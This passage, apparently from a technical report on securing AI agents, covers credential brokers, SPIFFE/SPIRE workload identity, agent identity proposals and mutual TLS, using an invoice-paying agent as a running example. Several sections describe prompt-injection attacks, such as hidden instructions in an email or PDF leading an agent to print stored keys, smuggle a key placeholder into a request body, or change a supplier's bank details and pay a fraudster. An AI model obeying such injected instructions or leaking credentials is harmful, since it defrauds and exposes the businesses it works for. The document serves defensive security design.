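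Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, OAuth token renewal, browser tools or a connected service that an attacker had taken over. They also did not check how the product encrypts stored keys or separates one customer from another. They are all Corvic employees and ran the tests in their own account. The results are a useful check that the basic mechanism works, but they don't show how well the product would resist an independent attacker. Kenney and colleagues recommend independent penetration testing and say that running an established prompt-injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step.

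### A sidecar for nine healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an audit of nine agents in use at a healthcare technology company. The audit, on 11 March 2026, found 12 API keys in the shell startup file of one agent's machine. On two machines, every user could read the file with the agent's stored credentials, and a third machine had a cloud key in its startup file. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity.

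The repairs removed the keys from the startup files and restricted access to the credential files. But they left backups of the startup files, which presumably still contained the keys. An agent could also still read its own credential file, so a prompt injection could have exposed it.

Maiti's remedy is a sidecar, a small container that runs beside the agent's container and holds its keys. To call its model, the agent sends an ordinary request to an address on its own machine. The sidecar adds the model provider's key and forwards the request. It also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. An intruder in the agent's container can send requests through the sidecar but cannot read the keys. Because the two containers share a machine, Maiti adds gVisor, software that handles the container's calls to the operating system, keeping the agent away from the real kernel.

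The paper reports that the sidecar eliminates this class of exposure, but gives no measurements to support this. The company used three versions of its virtual machines during the 90 days the paper covers, and the latest, from 9 March, still kept credentials in a file with restricted permissions. The sidecar is part of the system the company was moving to. The audit is therefore good evidence that keys accumulate on agents' machines, but the sidecar is still a plausible design without reported results.

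The auditor was itself an AI agent with login access to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this access made it the most valuable target in the fleet.

### Brokers in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Docker's products

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, at first kept the harness, the sandbox and the credentials in one container. Anthropic explains that an attacker therefore only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have used the tokens found there to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the harness out of the container and now has several ways to keep credentials away from the code Claude writes.

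For tools that use the MCP standard, Anthropic stores OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude calls the tool through a proxy, which receives a token tied to the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call. The harness never receives the credential.

For Git, Anthropic uses an access token to copy the repository into the sandbox and set up the connection for later uploads. Claude never handles the token. The security of this arrangement depends on where the token is then stored, which Anthropic does not explain in its post. Git often stores such tokens in a plain configuration file, which code in the sandbox could read.

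Command-line programs usually expect a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a sandbox where that variable holds only a placeholder, so running `printenv` doesn't reveal the real key. The real key replaces the placeholder only when a request leaves for a host that the customer has approved. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, if the key is changed, running sessions use the new one on their next call.

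The firm Pluto Security examined the service and considers the vault its strongest security feature. The firm also found that the sandbox has unrestricted Internet access by default. In that configuration, the vault still protects the key, but a manipulated agent can send the buyer's documents anywhere.

OpenAI uses the same placeholder method in its hosted sandboxes. Customers list the hosts the sandbox can connect to and, separately, the hosts that may receive the secret. A customer could therefore let the invoice agent visit a supplier's website without letting the broker send the accounting key there. Unlike Anthropic's service, OpenAI's requires a new session before a replacement secret takes effect.

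Docker, which makes software for running containers, offers a broker that runs on a developer's own computer. Docker's *Credentials* describes it as a proxy that looks up the right credential and overwrites the authentication header of each matching request. The sandbox receives only a dummy value.

### Requests that cause trouble for brokers

A broker adds the accounting key to requests addressed to the accounting service. But the service might repeat a request, including the key, in an error message. The harness would then copy that message into the model context, where the broker was meant to keep the key from appearing. Kenney and colleagues' echo tests don't cover this case, because they used only sites that were not supposed to receive the key. The broker can filter responses for the key, though the filter can miss encoded copies. Anthropic's broker changes only outgoing requests, so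 it does not do this filtering.

A related problem arises if the broker replaces placeholders wherever they appear in a request. An injected instruction could tell the agent to write `__accounting_key__` in the notes of an invoice. The broker would put the real key there, the accounting service would save the note, and the agent could then read the key back. Anthropic lets customers restrict replacement to headers, and recommends this because the body of a request often contains material the agent is working with. By default, Anthropic's broker replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body.

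A service can also answer with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. If the broker follows the redirect itself and keeps the header containing the key, it may send the key to an untrusted server. Returning the redirect to the agent is safer because the broker then checks the agent's next request like any other. The broker has no rule for the untrusted address, so it adds no key.

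Some services never receive the secret. Amazon's cloud platform, for example, has the client sign the request with its secret. A program that signs with a placeholder produces an invalid signature, and swapping in the real secret afterwards doesn't fix it. OpenAI advises customers to keep such a secret in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. A broker could also compute the signature itself, but its developers would have to implement each service's signing scheme.

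When a service exchanges a key for a temporary token, the placeholder works, but the service's reply contains a real token. Anthropic warns that this token reaches the sandbox unaltered. The customer should do the exchange outside the sandbox and store the token in the vault.

Every broker has the drawback of collecting many keys in one place. Posta admits that his gateway creates a database of every user's tokens for every connected service. With the LiteLLM compromise in mind, Hartman wants the component that holds the keys to have no command shell and little network access. Posta's company encrypts the stored tokens and has a separate program authorise each decryption, so a thief who copies the database cannot read them.

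Restricting who can use a broker matters as much as storing the credentials securely. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a customer's workspace could start a session that used the workspace's vaults. A thief with that key could have used the connected services without reading any of their credentials.

### The confused deputy

A broker that works correctly can still authenticate a fraudulent request. Suppose a fraudster sends an email that appears to come from a regular supplier. In hidden text, the fraudster claims that the supplier has changed banks and instructs the agent to update the record and pay the attached invoice for $8,400. The agent asks the accounting service to change the supplier's account number. The broker recognises the agent, finds the accounting service on its list and adds the key to the request. The agent then asks the payments agent to pay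 the invoice to the account on record. The fraudster receives the money, even though no key leaked or reached the model.

The agent is the confused deputy here. The broker can identify the program making a request and the request's destination, but not whose instructions the agent is following. In Kenney and colleagues' own scoring, moving keys into their product lowers the threat score for indirect prompt injection only from 25 to 12.

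The simplest improvement is a key with fewer permissions. If the accounting key is read-only, the agent cannot change the supplier's record. But the agent can still put the fraudster's account number directly into the payment request, and the buyer cannot remove its authority to request payments without making the agent useless. Some services don't offer limited keys. Hartman adds that an attacker who controls several agents may be able to combine their narrow permissions into broader access.

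A proxying broker can enforce limits that the key lacks. For example, it can allow purchase-order lookups and refuse every change to a supplier. The payment request travels over mutual TLS, so the component that holds the agent's private key, or the payments company, should check it. A $10,000 cap on each payment would stop a very large theft but not this $8,400 one. An attacker can also split a larger sum into several invoices, though a limit on the daily total helps with that. Maiti's limits on rate, size and destination would not help much, because a fraudulent payment request looks the same as a genuine one by those measures.

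Checking a payment's contents with ordinary code outside the model is more effective. The code could require the account number to match a supplier list that the agent cannot edit, and the amount to match an open purchase order. Kenney and colleagues recommend a fixed check of this kind on every action and cite CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues. CaMeL uses the user's original request to determine which steps and data flows are legitimate, then enforces these limits when the agent calls a tool.

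The supplier list would have stopped the example attack. But suppliers change banks, and new suppliers have no entry, so someone has to update the list. If that person relies on the same mailbox, the fraudster can deceive them instead. Hartman also proposes watching for unusual behaviour, but that is less promising here because this agent normally pays suppliers.

Human approval is left for the cases that the rules cannot settle. In Hartman's scheme, low-risk requests go through automatically. Moderate-risk requests go to the person responsible for the agent and are refused if nobody answers within five minutes. High-risk requests also require the approver to log in with a security key or similar device. People who see many harmless requests start to approve them without looking, so the scheme limits how many requests an agent can send and occasionally inserts a test. He concedes that technical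 measures cannot fully solve this problem.

Hartman's design also lets a manipulated agent try to persuade the person who approves its request. The agent's form includes a written reason for the request, which the PDP must ignore because an attacker may have influenced it, but the approver's screen displays the same text. This contradicts Hartman's conclusion that persuasive wording poses no remaining risk. The buyer's approval screen should instead show facts from the buyer's own records, such as the old and new account numbers and the date of the change. The approver can then call the supplier on a number the buyer already had, not the one in the email.

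With these checks in place, the fraudster's easiest option is probably to become an approved supplier and send inflated invoices that match real purchase orders. Human accounts departments face the same fraud, and a broker does not detect it.

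## What an agent's certificate identifies and how it is issued

Before a broker adds a key to a request, it checks which agent is calling. If the invoice agent identifies itself with a token, someone has to put that token in a file on the agent's machine, and anyone who can read the file can pose as the agent. Encrypting the file doesn't help much, because the agent then needs a decryption key. Engineers call this need for a credential to obtain other credentials the secret-zero problem.

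The usual solution replaces the first secret with facts the surrounding system can check. A cloud provider can confirm which virtual machine is making a request, and an operating system can identify the program at the other end of a local connection. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for giving workloads identities in this way, and SPIRE is software that implements them. Hartman builds his broker on both.

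A SPIFFE ID is a name of the form `spiffe://<trust-domain>/<path>`. A trust domain is the set of workloads whose identities one authority vouches for, in this case all the buyer's programs. The invoice agent could be `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent`. To prove its right to that name, the agent uses an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which is usually a certificate in the format TLS uses. SPIFFE also defines token formats, including the JWT-SVID, a bearer token that provides no proof of possession.

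### From a new machine to a signed certificate

SPIRE has a central server, which holds the CA signing key, and a small program on each host. SPIRE's developers named this program the SPIRE Agent, although it involves no AI, so "node program" is less confusing. The invoice agent gets its certificate as follows:

1. Registration. An administrator creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. It contains the SPIFFE ID, the hosts where the workload may run, and the properties its process must have, known as selectors. A selector can be a user account, such as `unix:uid:1001`, or a particular container image.
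2. Node attestation. The node program starts on the buyer's server and sends evidence of which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, this can be a document signed by Amazon that identifies the virtual machine. Any program on the machine can fetch the document, so by default the SPIRE server accepts it only once per machine. The server then issues the node program its own certificate.
3. Key generation. The node program downloads the registration entries for its host and generates a key pair for the invoice agent. It sends the server the public key and keeps the private key.
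4. Signing. The server checks the entry and signs a certificate that ties the public key to the SPIFFE ID.
5. Workload attestation. The harness connects to the node program through a local socket, without a password. The node program asks the operating system which process is at the other end and looks up its properties. These must match every selector in the entry.
6. Delivery. The node program gives the harness the certificate, the private key, and the CA certificates it needs to check other workloads.
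7. Renewal. Well before the certificate expires, the node program generates a new key pair, gets a new certificate and passes both to the harness.

A machine outside the cloud can prove its identity with a security chip. If the machine has no chip, an administrator can give its node program a join token that works once. The token is again an initial secret that could be stolen, but a thief would have to use it before the real machine does.

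The private key ends up in the memory of the node program and the harness. The SPIRE server and the model never receive it. But how well the key is protected depends on how precise the selectors are. SPIRE includes a command that fetches a certificate and writes its private key to a file. If the entry requires only the right user account, and the shell tool for damaged attachments runs under the same account as the harness, a hidden instruction in a PDF could get the model to run that command and print the file, just as `printenv` exposed the accounting key.

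A selector for the executable file does not always prevent this. If the harness is a Python program, its executable is the Python interpreter, so any other Python script run under that account would match. It is safer to run the shell tool under a separate account, in a sandbox that cannot reach the socket. Even this does not stop a malicious package like the compromised LiteLLM, because the package runs inside the harness process and matches every selector.

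Hartman writes that the lifetime of an agent's SVID limits the damage if the agent's identity is compromised. This holds when an intruder only copies the key, but not when the intruder remains in the harness process and keeps receiving new keys.

### What the name should refer to

SPIFFE lets administrators choose what the path in a SPIFFE ID means. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity. The buyer must still decide what counts as one agent. Suppose its finance department also runs an expenses agent, and several employees use both.

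| One identity per | Example path | What the payments company's log shows | What a thief with the key can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | `/finance` | A finance program requested the payment | Act as either agent |
| Agent | `/finance/invoice-agent` | The invoice agent requested it | Request any payment the invoice agent may request |
| User | `/finance/invoice-agent/maria` | The invoice agent requested it for Maria | Request payments within Maria's limits |
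| Session | `/finance/invoice-agent/7f3a` | One particular run of the agent requested it | Act within that run's limits, if it has any |

A single identity for the whole service is easiest to manage, but it makes an incident hard to investigate. If a strange payment request arrives from `/finance`, the log doesn't show which agent sent it. The payments company also can't block the compromised agent without blocking the other one.

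Giving an agent a separate identity for each user narrows its permissions, but it discloses employees' names to the payments company and doesn't suit an agent that works overnight on no particular user's behalf. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) points out that the same agent may alternate between acting for a user and acting independently. South also warns that many agents now act indistinguishably from their users, which makes it hard to establish who did what. A good log entry therefore needs to identify both the agent and the user.

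Session identities give the most precise log, but every run needs a new name. An agent that starts a new session for each of 200 invoices a day needs 200 names a day, and the buyer has to record what each one was for. Session identities reduce the damage from a stolen key only if the payments company treats one session differently from another. If it accepts any path that begins with `/finance/invoice-agent`, a stolen session key is as useful as the agent's own key until the certificate expires.

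One identity per agent is probably the best default for the buyer. The user and the session can go in separate fields of the log. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to contain the agent's identifier, the user or system it acts for, and an identifier for the request, among other things. These records give an investigator most of the information a longer name would, and the payments company needs only one rule for the agent. Session identities become worthwhile when each run has its own container and spending limit.

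According to the IETF draft on credential delegation, SPIFFE needs an administrator to set up identities in advance, whereas systems create agents on demand and in large numbers. This objection applies more to per-session identities than to per-agent identities, where one registration entry can cover any number of copies with the same properties. Software can create per-session entries automatically, but it then needs authority to assign names, so the buyer has to protect it almost as carefully as the CA.

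### Two agents in one process

To save memory, the buyer might run the invoice agent and the expenses agent in the same harness process. Each has its own instructions, tools and model context, but the operating system treats them as one process. SPIRE cannot distinguish them, because workload attestation finds the same properties whichever agent is calling. If the administrator has registered both names with matching selectors, the node program delivers both certificates and their private keys to the process, and the harness picks which certificate and key to use.

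This arrangement can still withstand a hostile email if fixed code picks the certificate and the model cannot run code in the process. It does not protect against a malicious package or a serious bug in either agent. All the code in a process can read the same memory, so a request under the expenses agent's name proves only that the shared process sent it.

Running the agents in separate containers, or at least under separate user accounts, creates a real boundary between them, but it takes more memory and makes each agent slower to start. If the buyer can't accept that, it is more accurate to register a single name for the shared process and have the harness record which agent made each request. The record helps with ordinary troubleshooting, though an intruder in the harness could falsify it. The payments company should therefore give the shared name only the permissions it would give to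 either agent.

### What the certificate leaves out

When the payments agent checks the invoice agent's certificate, it verifies that the program at the other end holds a key that the buyer's CA has bound to the name `/finance/invoice-agent`. The certificate doesn't identify the model, its instructions, the available tools or the current task. A developer could rewrite the agent's instructions and give it a tool for editing supplier records, and the certificate would renew as before. Kasselman and colleagues allow credentials to carry other attributes, such as attestation evidence, but the recipient needs rules for interpreting them.

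A correct identity can make an attack harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (1 May 2026) describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries all carry the trusted agent's real name, so they look legitimate and detection takes longer.

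### Adding the developer, code and operator

In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues leave checks on an agent's software to the issuer of its certificate. Before signing or renewing the certificate, the issuer can examine the agent's "posture", which includes measurements of the software, the origin of its code, its configuration and evidence from the hardware. The result can determine whether the agent gets a certificate, which name it contains and how long it lasts. The draft doesn't require any particular check. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's authors, argues that agent identity has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap, because the necessary parts already exist.

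Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, argue that a workload name is too little for agents that work across companies. A SPIFFE certificate, they object, binds a key only to a running workload. They propose an Agent Identity Card with four parts:

| Part | What it records | Check before issuance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's signing key | The developer has enrolled with the registry |
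| Code | A digest, or fingerprint, of the code package or container image | The digest matches |
| Operator | The person who deployed the agent | A login, for example through Google or GitHub |
| Context | The customer account, environment and region | The registry records them |

A Global Agent Registry (GAR) issues the card, which has the form

AIC = Sign_GAR(DID_agent ‖ K_pub ‖ S_max)

where ‖ means that the values are joined together. DID_agent is an identifier derived from the developer, the code package and the deployment context. K_pub is the agent's public key, and S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent can ever have. The developer declares a set of permissions, the operator chooses S_max from within it, and the registry checks this before it signs. An operator, or someone who has stolen the operator's login, therefore cannot give an invoice agent permissions that its developer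 never declared.

The two designs differ less than Zou and colleagues suggest. SPIRE can also check code, because it can require a particular container image before it issues a certificate. But that check happens inside the buyer's company, and the payments company has to trust the result. With an identity card, the payments company could check the developer and the code digest itself. It would then need a list of acceptable digests, and the buyer would have to send it a new digest with every software update.

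Updates may cause a second problem, because an identifier derived from the code digest changes with each release. Zou and colleagues bind the agent's certified skills and tools to that identifier, so those credentials would also need replacing. Kasselman and colleagues want a stable identifier because permissions and audit records refer to it.

Zou and colleagues also claim that each of the four parts has its own independently verifiable signature, but their formula contains only the registry's signature. If the payments agent verifies only that signature, it relies on the registry to have checked everything else, and a thief with the registry's root key could forge all four parts at once. Their security analysis assumes that this key is safe and the registry is honest.

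Their rule for permissions is also difficult to apply to the invoice system. When two agents connect, the session gets at most the permissions that both agents have, S_max^A ∩ S_max^B. The invoice agent cannot move money, so it contacts the payments agent, which can. Read literally, the rule would remove the permission to move money from the session unless the invoice agent's card also included it.

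The paper is a proposal, and Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs, performance tests and deployment experience to later publications. They rate InterSAGE above the alternatives, but they compare designs rather than working systems under attack.

South's view falls between those of the two camps. He calls agents "a very specific set of workloads" and thinks existing OAuth standards work well inside one company. But he also says that agents differ fundamentally from traditional software because their behaviour is flexible and unpredictable, and that existing standards may fall short when agents work across organisations, as the invoice agent does. He warns against each vendor inventing its own identity system, because developers would have to build the same integration repeatedly and companies would have to maintain several security models.

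The IETF has moved towards the workload view. Its working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) has adopted the individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by 9 September 2026 had replaced it with a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make the text a standard. According to API Evangelist, WIMSE has not yet published any finished standard, and its charter covers the identity of running software but excludes static software identity and supply chains. Much of what Zou and colleagues want to add is therefore outside its remit.

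### A model replaced overnight

Suppose one of the buyer's engineers loads a new version of the model onto the rented GPU host at 2 a.m. and leaves the harness, instructions and tools unchanged. The new model reads invoices better but is more likely to follow hidden instructions. Later that morning, the invoice agent connects to the payments company as usual.

Under the workload approach, the certificate remains valid and renews normally because SPIRE checks the harness process on the buyer's server, and the model runs on a different machine. The buyer could include the model version in its posture check and refuse renewal until someone has tested the new version. The draft permits this but leaves the decision to each company. Without such a check, the payments company's log looks the same before and after the model change.

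The InterSAGE card doesn't reflect the change either. The model is not one of its four parts, and the code digest stays the same because the weights are not in the harness's package. If the buyer had included the weights in the agent's container image, the digest would have changed. But the registry checks the digest when it issues a card, so the old card could remain usable until it expired or someone revoked it. Zou and colleagues propose signed records of token usage that include the model's name and version. An auditor could later find the replacement in those records if the harness reports the actual version and not a fixed label such as "invoice-model".

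South's approach authenticates the agent's software as a trusted client, so the agent would pass that check too. He does identify the missing control, an automated way to verify that an agent's actions still match its goals and limits.

There are good reasons to keep the name when the model changes. If the name changed with every model update, the payments company would have to renew its permission for the buyer's invoice agent each time. Companies that use a hosted model may not know when the provider updates it. However, the payments company may have agreed to a high payment limit because of tests on the old model.

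The buyer could keep the name and still make the change visible by recording a digest of the weights and instructions with every payment request. It could also require someone to approve a change to either one before the certificate renews. The payments company would still have to trust the buyer's digest, unless hardware attestation from the GPU host confirmed which weights it had loaded.

### A registry that refuses unknown agents

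In their guidance of 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell developers to give each agent "a cryptographically anchored identity with its own unique keys or certificates". They also advise companies to keep a trusted registry that links each identity to an authorised role, periodically compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

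SPIRE's registration entries can do much of this, since a program that matches no entry gets no certificate. Comparing the entries with the running agents is still useful because it can find entries for agents that the buyer has retired. Another program with the same properties as a retired agent could claim its name. A registry of individual keys would be awkward because SPIRE generates a new key pair at each renewal. The buyer can instead register the name and accept any current key that its CA has certified for it.

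Registration is harder to apply to agents that create other agents. If the invoice agent starts a helper to read a long contract, the helper needs its own identity, and the registry must reject it until it is registered. The guidance allows delegation without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. It doesn't specify when a helper counts as a separate agent.

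The agencies go further than Kasselman and colleagues on software checks. They want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code, and to provide fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. It is unclear whether "code" includes model weights, so a company could follow this advice and still miss the overnight replacement.

Mutual TLS does not prove to a third party who wrote a request, although the agencies advise using it for all calls between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny what it sent. The invoice agent signs messages that set up the connection, but not the payment request that follows. Both sides protect that request with keys they share, so the payments company could have written it and could not prove otherwise to a court. The guidance separately recommends signing authorised commands, which would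 provide evidence of who sent the request.

The agencies acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature. The publications they cite from NIST, the US standards agency, cover zero-trust architecture (checking every request instead of trusting a network), secure software development and AI risk management in general, and none is a standard for agent identity.

They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, even with strong identity controls. On a strict reading, the buyer should not let its invoice agent request payments.

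## Mutual TLS between two agents, step by step

Once the invoice agent has a certificate and a private key, it can prove its identity in the TLS handshake, the exchange of messages that opens a connection. Mutual TLS adds the client's certificate and signature to the ordinary handshake and encrypts traffic the same way ordinary TLS does.

When the model outputs a payment request, the TLS library in the harness opens the connection and does the cryptography without the model, using the private key that SPIRE delivered. A hidden instruction in an email cannot make the library accept an invalid signature, because the library does not process the email.

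A sidecar can also do this work. In Diagrid's *Making Agent to Agent (A2A) Communication Secure and Reliable with Dapr*, Dapr sidecars set up mutual TLS between agents written in any language. But a sidecar uses the agent's identity for every program that can reach it, so the buyer has to prevent its shell tool and PDF reader from reaching the sidecar.

### The handshake, message by message

In Rescorla's specification of TLS 1.3, a full handshake with client authentication goes as follows:

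1. ClientHello. The invoice agent sends a fresh random number, the encryption methods and signature algorithms it supports, and a key share. The key share is the public half of a temporary key pair that the agent has just generated for this connection.
2. ServerHello. The payments agent chooses an encryption method and replies with its own random number and key share. Both sides compute the same secret from the key shares and encrypt all later messages with keys derived from it.
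3. CertificateRequest. After a short message with the remaining settings, the payments agent asks for a client certificate. It lists the signature algorithms it accepts and can also name the CAs it trusts. Ordinary TLS omits this message, and a client that doesn't receive it must not send a certificate.
4. Server's Certificate. The payments agent sends its certificate and any intermediate certificates that link it to a CA the buyer trusts.
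5. Server's CertificateVerify. The payments agent signs a hash of the transcript, which is every handshake message so far, including its own certificate.
6. Server's Finished. The payments agent sends an authentication code for the transcript, computed with a key derived from the shared secret.
7. Client's Certificate. The invoice agent checks what it has received. If everything is valid, it sends its own certificate.
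8. Client's CertificateVerify. The invoice agent signs a hash of the transcript, which now also contains the payments agent's signature and Finished message.
9. Client's Finished. The invoice agent sends its own authentication code. The payment request can follow immediately.

Messages 2 to 6 can travel together, and so can messages 7 to 9 and the payment request. The invoice agent waits for one round trip before sending the request, as with ordinary TLS. If a round trip between the companies takes 40 milliseconds, both kinds of handshake delay the request by about 40 milliseconds plus computing time. Mutual TLS adds one signature by the client, the server's checks on it, and the data in the client's certificate. If an agent keeps the connection open for many requests, this overhead occurs only once.

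A sidecar, like a broker, also adds a hop to every request, even on an open connection. For an agent that makes many small calls, the extra hop probably matters more than the handshake.

Encrypting everything after the ServerHello also hides the certificates from anyone recording the traffic. In TLS 1.2, the client's certificate usually crosses the network unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could read the name `/finance/invoice-agent`.

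### What each signature proves

Each CertificateVerify message contains a signature of this form:

signature = Sign(private key, 64 spaces ‖ label ‖ zero byte ‖ Hash(transcript))

The label is "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify" or "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify", depending on who signs. The different labels prevent an attacker from presenting a server's signature as a client's, which matters for an agent that acts as both server and client.

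The payments agent's signature proves that someone holding the private key for its certificate took part in this handshake. The invoice agent's signature proves the same for the client's certificate. It also covers the certificate of the server it is connecting to, here the payments agent, so if the invoice agent connects to a different, dishonest server, that server cannot reuse the signature to pose as the invoice agent to the payments agent.

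A fraudster who has copied the invoice agent's certificate from a server log can send it in message 7, but cannot produce the signature in message 8 without the private key. A signature recorded from an earlier connection doesn't help, because it covers that connection's random numbers and key shares, and the current specification forbids either side from reusing a key share. The signature check fails, and the payments agent must close the connection.

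A fraudster who controls the network between the two companies could also relay messages. If the fraudster passes them on unchanged, the handshake succeeds, but the fraudster has neither temporary private key and so cannot read or alter the payment request. If the fraudster substitutes other key shares, the two agents' transcripts differ and the signature checks fail.

The Finished messages complete the proof by connecting these identities to the encryption keys:

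Finished = HMAC(finished key, Hash(transcript))

HMAC is a standard way to compute an authentication code with a shared secret key. Each side derives the finished key from the secret that the key shares produced, so a correct code shows that the other side has the same secret and processed the same messages. From then on, only the parties that completed the handshake can encrypt data on this connection.

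None of this stops a thief who has copied the private key as well as the certificate.

### Settings that weaken client authentication

A CertificateRequest doesn't force the client to authenticate. A client without a suitable certificate sends an empty Certificate message, and the server may either close the connection or continue without authenticating the client. The server has the same choice if the client's certificate comes from an unknown CA.

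Server software often offers both choices as settings, with names such as "optional" and "required". The payments company might choose the optional setting while it moves its customers from API keys to certificates. Anyone can then complete a handshake, so the application has to check whether the client authenticated. If the developers assume that every client has authenticated, a fraudster can get in by sending no certificate.

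The invoice agent finishes its side of the handshake as soon as it sends message 9, so completing the handshake does not confirm that the payments agent has accepted its certificate. The payment request may already be on its way when the payments agent rejects the certificate. The harness should therefore wait for the payments agent's reply before it records that the payment was requested.

Resumption lets a client reconnect with a faster handshake, using a ticket the server gave it after an earlier full handshake. Both sides prove they know a secret connected with the ticket, and neither sends a certificate or signs anything. Rescorla allows a ticket to last up to seven days, while an agent's certificate may last only an hour, so the payments agent could accept a connection based on a certificate that expired days ago. A thief who copied the ticket and its secret from the harness's memory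 could also connect without the agent's private key.

The specification recommends that servers limit how long they keep extending an old handshake, taking into account the certificate's lifetime, the chance that someone has revoked it, and the time since the client last signed. The payments company can do this by issuing no ticket that outlives the client's certificate, or by turning tickets off.

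With a ticket, a client can send a request, called early data, alongside its first message, which saves another round trip. The server hasn't yet contributed a fresh random number, so an attacker who records the message may be able to send it again. A repeated status query is usually harmless, but a repeated payment request could pay a supplier twice. The payments company should refuse payment requests that arrive as early data, and give each payment a unique identifier so its software can recognise duplicates.

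### From a valid certificate to a permitted request

TLS provides the signatures but leaves much of the judgment about certificates to the software that uses it. Rescorla places detailed certificate validation outside the specification and requires each protocol that runs over TLS to define how it verifies identities. For a payment request, the payments company needs five checks:

1. Chain. The certificate leads, signature by signature, to a CA that the payments company trusts for this customer.
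2. Dates. The current time is between the certificate's start and end dates. This check needs an accurate clock.
3. Permitted use. A certificate can contain a field called Extended Key Usage (EKU), which lists what its key is for. The invoice agent's certificate must allow client authentication, and the payments agent's certificate must allow server authentication.
4. Name. The certificate contains exactly the SPIFFE ID that the payments company has on file for this agent.
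5. Authorization. This agent may make this request. For example, it may request payments from the buyer's account up to an agreed limit, but not change that limit.

TLS libraries usually perform the first three checks during the handshake. The last two depend on the payments company's own rules. The authorization check has to run for every request because one connection can carry many requests.

A common error is to stop after the third check. An engineer loads the buyer's CA certificate into the payments server, sets client certificates to "required" and confirms that connections without one fail. This looks like access control. But SPIRE issues certificates to all of the buyer's registered workloads, so any of them can now request payments. In the following table, the buyer's CA has signed all four certificates, and a server that checks only the chain, dates and permitted use would accept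 them all:

| SPIFFE ID in the certificate | Correct decision on a payment request | Error that lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent` | Allow, within the agreed limit | None |
| `spiffe://buyer.example/marketing/newsletter-agent` | Refuse | No check on the name |
| `spiffe://buyer.example/finance/invoice-agent-test` | Refuse | Comparing only the beginning of the name |
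| `spiffe://othercustomer.example/finance/invoice-agent` | Refuse | Trusting the buyer's CA for every customer's names |

The last certificate would exist only if someone had misused the buyer's CA. The payments company can limit the damage by accepting each customer's CA only for that customer's trust domain. Otherwise, an intruder who misused the least careful customer's CA could request payments as any other customer.

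The same error can occur on the invoice agent's side. TLS libraries normally compare the server's web address with the DNS names in its certificate, but a SPIFFE certificate may contain only a SPIFFE ID. The connection then fails, and a programmer may turn off the name check to get it working. After that, any workload with a certificate from the payments company's CA could pose as the payments agent. The programmer should instead replace the check with an exact comparison against the payments agent's SPIFFE ID.

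### How two companies can trust each other's certificates

The first check assumes that each company already knows which CAs to trust for the other. There are three common ways to arrange this.

The two companies can share a private CA. The payments company might run one for its customers and use it to certify the invoice agent. This is easy to set up because everyone installs the same CA certificate. But anyone who operates the CA or breaks into it can create a false invoice agent. In a dispute about a payment, the buyer could reasonably object that the payments company could have made the request itself. A buyer that deals with ten such companies also needs ten certificates, each with its own renewal process.

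With federation, each company keeps its own CA and gives the other a trust bundle, the set of CA certificates for its trust domain. The payments company stores the buyer's bundle under `buyer.example` and uses it only for names in that domain. If either company then issued a certificate in the other's name, the other's partners would reject it. Federation lets the payments company check the buyer's names, but doesn't authorize those names to do anything.

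Federated companies need to keep their copies of each other's bundles current because CAs replace their signing keys. SPIFFE lets each company publish its current bundle at a web address, which the other company's software checks regularly. If that software stops fetching updates, it will eventually reject genuine agents. The first exchange needs particular care because an attacker who replaces the buyer's bundle with their own can impersonate any of the buyer's agents. To prevent this, the two companies can compare a fingerprint of the bundle by phone or protect the web address with an ordinary public server certificate.

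The third option is for each agent to use a certificate from a public CA, the kind that browsers trust. The companies don't need to exchange anything because their software already includes a list of public CAs. But the certificate typically proves only control of a DNS name, such as `agent.buyer.example`, not a role within the company. Anyone who owns a domain can get one from the same CA, so a missing name check is far more dangerous than with a private CA. SSL.com, itself a public CA, warns in *Removal of the Client Authentication EKU from TLS Server Certificates* that some systems might trust any client certificate from a public CA. A fraudster could get into such a system with a certificate for a newly registered domain.

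| | Shared private CA | Exchanged trust bundles | Public certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each company installs | The shared CA's certificate | The partner's bundle, for the partner's names only | Usually nothing new |
| Whose CA could certify a false invoice agent | The shared CA | The buyer's CA | Any public CA that the payments company accepts |
| Main continuing work | Enrolling each agent with the shared CA | Keeping bundles current | Maintaining exact lists of permitted names |
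| Prospects for client certificates | Unaffected by browser rules | Unaffected by browser rules | Public CAs are withdrawing them |

Federation suits the invoice system best, because the buyer already runs SPIRE and neither company has to let the other certify its agents. The payments company can take part without running SPIRE if it installs the buyer's CA certificates by hand, restricts them to the buyer's names, and makes someone responsible for updating them.

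### Why public CAs are ending client certificates

Many public certificates used to allow both server and client authentication, so a company could also use its web server's certificate when that server called a partner. Google is ending this practice through the rules for the Chrome Root Store, the list of CAs that Chrome trusts.

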